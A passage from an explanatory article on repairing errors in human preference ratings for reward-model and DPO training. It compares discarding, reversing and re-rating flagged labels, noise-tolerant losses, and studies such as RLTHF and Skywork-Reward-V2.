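| Has others re-rate them, with 20% error | 10,000 | 10% | 6,400 |
| Has others re-rate them carefully, with 5% error | 10,000 | 6.3% | 7,700 |

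Reversing does worse than discarding because it makes 1,000 correct ratings wrong while fixing 1,500 errors. If 90 percent of the flags were right and the software still found 1,500 errors, reversing would leave the equivalent of about 7,500 error-free ratings, compared with 6,500 for discarding.

Re-rating costs as much as buying 2,500 new ratings but adds about three times as much information, even if the second group of raters is no more careful than the first. The advantage comes from knowing which ratings are more likely to be wrong. If the developer picked 2,500 ratings at random, they would contain about 500 errors, and re-rating them with a 20 percent error rate would still leave about 500.

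None of this applies to systematic errors. Re-rating corrects those only if the new raters don't share the habit that caused them, for instance because someone has warned them about it.

Gao and colleagues tested the effect of discarding close comparisons. When errors fell mostly on close pairs, removing comparisons where the better answer's predicted chance of winning was below 80 percent produced consistently better models, even though it cut the data by more than half. It didn't help against random errors, because the remaining comparisons contained just as large a share of them. Raising the threshold much further made the results worse. The researchers identified close pairs with the same reward model that defined which answer was better, an advantage no real developer would have.

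### Training that allows for errors

A developer can also leave the ratings alone and change how the model learns from them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for one noise-tolerant loss, robust DPO. If L is the ordinary penalty for the recorded choice, L′ is the penalty for the opposite choice and ε is the error rate, the corrected penalty is

((1 − ε) × L − ε × L′) / (1 − 2ε)

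The idea also works for a reward model. In the first section's example, the penalty was 0.37 when the rater chose A and 1.17 when the rater chose B. With ε at 0.2, these become 0.10 and 1.44. If A is the careful choice, 80 percent of ratings record A and 20 percent record B, so the average penalty is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 1.44 = 0.37, the same as it would have been without errors.

The correction restores the average size of the gaps, but it can't identify which ratings are wrong. The 10,000 ratings in the example still carry only about as much information as 3,600 correct ones. Each rating also has more influence on the model, because the difference between the two penalties grows from 0.8 to 1.33.

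The developer has to supply the error rate, and published estimates differ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 5 to 20 percent as typical. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) says it may exceed 20 percent. Gao and colleagues cite 19 to 37 percent for crowd workers, but count every disagreement with the reference answer as an error, including differences of taste. Overestimating the rate is risky. If people prefer A by 90 to 10 and the true error rate is 10 percent, the data show 82 to 18. A correction for 20 percent error would imply that (0.82 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 103 percent of people prefer A, so training would keep pushing the scores apart.

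*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested robust DPO when it was given the true error rate. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback with three increasing shares of reversed labels. They compared each result with a model trained for two passes on unaltered labels, so a 50 percent win rate means no loss.

| Training | Unaltered labels | Few reversed | More reversed | Most reversed |
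|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, ordinary DPO | 37.8% | 33.6% | 30.1% | 26.4% |
| One pass, robust DPO | – | 34.1% | 30.1% | 26.8% |
| Two passes, ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Two passes, robust DPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |

Robust DPO made almost no difference after one pass but gained 3.5 to 5.5 points after two, possibly because a model learns the general pattern first and memorises individual mistakes later.

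The paper's method, which gives less weight to ratings that look unreliable, averaged 39.3 percent after one pass over altered labels, compared with 30.0 percent for ordinary DPO. But it also beat DPO by 11 points on the unaltered labels, so much of its advantage seems to come from learning faster rather than from handling errors.

In another test, the method with one setting reversed 27 to 85 percent of the wrong labels, depending on how clear-cut they were. This made the labels more accurate but didn't improve the estimate of people's preferences. If a doubtful rating already has almost no weight, reversing it may barely improve the estimate.

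Losses designed for random errors can fail when errors follow a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reversed HH-RLHF labels to make shorter answers appear better. When at least 20 percent of labels were reversed, Dr.DPO, a noise-tolerant loss, was less accurate than ordinary DPO. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, three other noise-tolerant losses, including robust DPO, performed moderately better than ordinary DPO when errors depended on the answers. The two papers tested different losses and error patterns, so a developer would need to test their own combination of the two.

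*When Human Preferences Flip* also proposes learning the chance that a rating is wrong from features such as length. The estimates closely matched the true chances, but the researchers had added the errors themselves. With real ratings, the method might treat a sincere preference for short answers as an error.

### Sending a small share to people

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these repairs. GPT-4o first rates every comparison, and the researchers train a reward model on its choices. They then rank the comparisons by how well the reward model's scores agree with GPT-4o's choices. They keep the choices with strong agreement, reverse those with the strongest disagreement and send some of the remaining doubtful comparisons to people. Each human rating counts four times in the next round of training, and the process repeats.

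On HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from 74.7 percent with GPT-4o's ratings alone to 89.6 percent when people rated 6 percent of the comparisons. On a dataset of summaries, it rose from 78.8 to 88.0 percent when people rated 7 percent. Having people rate the same number of randomly chosen comparisons helped much less.

The researchers also trained language models on the resulting data and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their answers with those of the starting model.

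| Source of ratings | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus human ratings chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human ratings throughout | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Using 6 percent of the human ratings produced a better model than using all of them, but no new people took part. The "human" ratings came from the existing datasets, after the researchers had trained a reward model on them and reversed every label that conflicted with its predictions. This reversed 25 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20 percent in the summaries.

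After this step, the supposed human label for each comparison is the answer that this reward model scores higher. The 89.6 percent therefore measures how well one reward model was trained to match another, which may be much easier than predicting real people's choices. Xu and colleagues made the change because errors in the original labels would have penalised their method unfairly. Their result is good evidence that choosing doubtful comparisons beats choosing at random, but it doesn't show that a developer could cut human rating by 94 percent.

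The reversal itself is a simpler test of automatic correction. DPO training on the original HH-RLHF labels gave a win rate of 51.0 percent, which rose to 55.7 percent after the reversal. On the summaries, the rate rose from 59.4 to 60.2 percent, a difference within the margin of error for about 4,000 test prompts.

Correcting labels also wasn't enough on its own. In a version that started with ratings from the cheaper GPT-4o mini, accuracy on HH-RLHF was 87.7 percent after five rounds. When the researchers stopped giving human ratings extra weight and kept the doubtful AI ratings in the training data, accuracy reached only 75.8 percent, less than a point above where it started.

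### Better ratings or more of them

Repairing a dataset can improve the reward model trained on it because the data is cleaner or because there is more of it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers some of the best evidence for separating the two effects. The team collected 40 million comparisons from public sources, many labelled by AI models, and kept 26 million after checking. In an experiment on an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons didn't improve the starting reward model, but adding checked comparisons from the same collection did.

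In the first of eight rounds, filtering the data with AI models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering with human checks raised it by 2.3. Both filtered sets were smaller than the unchecked one, so the amount of data can't explain the human checkers' advantage.

What the people had in front of them mattered a great deal.

| What the human checkers could use | Average score | Gain |
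|---|---|---|
| No new human checks | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and specific advice on judging it | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and the full checking rules | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The three groups of comparisons differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone checked them, so the gain of 0.4 could be due to chance. The gain of 3.2 is too large to be chance, though the same people worked under all three conditions and may have improved with practice. The result fits the earlier finding that reviewers need sources or tools to catch errors they share with raters. It also suggests that paying people to reread the same two answers may be a poor use of money.

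The checkers remained responsible for the final choice, but they used AI to run code and help with other checks. The gain therefore came from human judgement combined with good tools and rules.

The researchers also reversed labels in the discarded pool and put those comparisons back, which raised their best model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6. The gain suggests that many of the labels were the wrong way round, but the higher-scoring model also trained on more data. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need to compare it with a model trained on the same number of additional comparisons that had passed the checks without reversal.

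A developer can make a similar comparison on a smaller scale. If a filter removes 2,500 of 10,000 ratings, the developer could train one reward model on the remaining 7,500 and another on 7,500 chosen at random. Any reliable difference between the two models comes from which ratings were used.

### What repair costs

The most thorough repairs take a lot of work. Liu, Zeng and colleagues required their checkers to use a search engine for factual tasks, and Xu and colleagues trained a new reward model in every round. A developer with only a few thousand ratings might do better to have people redo all the doubtful ones once.

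Filtering can also remove the comparisons a reward model most needs. When checking HH-RLHF, Liu, Yi and colleagues told GPT-4 that no choice was possible if both answers were harmful. They then removed 903 of the 2,307 comparisons in one harmlessness test set, or 39 percent, as toxic. In many of these, the rater had presumably picked the less harmful of two bad answers. The reward model has to score such pairs too, because a model in training can produce two bad answers.

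Reversing a minority's ratings harms that minority more than discarding them. Discarding them makes the reward model too confident in the majority's favourite answer, as explained earlier. Reversing them has the same effect and also adds votes for that answer that nobody cast. In one dataset described earlier, removing inconsistent raters changed 18.6 percent of the majority verdicts, even with no labels reversed.

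Repairing ratings with an existing reward model also tends to confirm what that model has already learned. In the large automatic stage of the Skywork project, Liu, Zeng and colleagues kept a comparison without further checking whenever their best reward model agreed with its label.

Before reversing labels automatically, a developer can have reviewers judge 100 randomly chosen flagged comparisons without seeing the original choice or the reward model's scores. If the reviewers agree with the original rater in 40 cases and find no clear winner in another 20, reversing all 100 would fix at most 40 errors and make at least 40 sound ratings wrong. Discarding the flagged ratings or paying for careful re-rating would then be better. Either way, the developer should keep a record of the original labels, because some of the supposed errors may turn out to be right if the guideline later changes.
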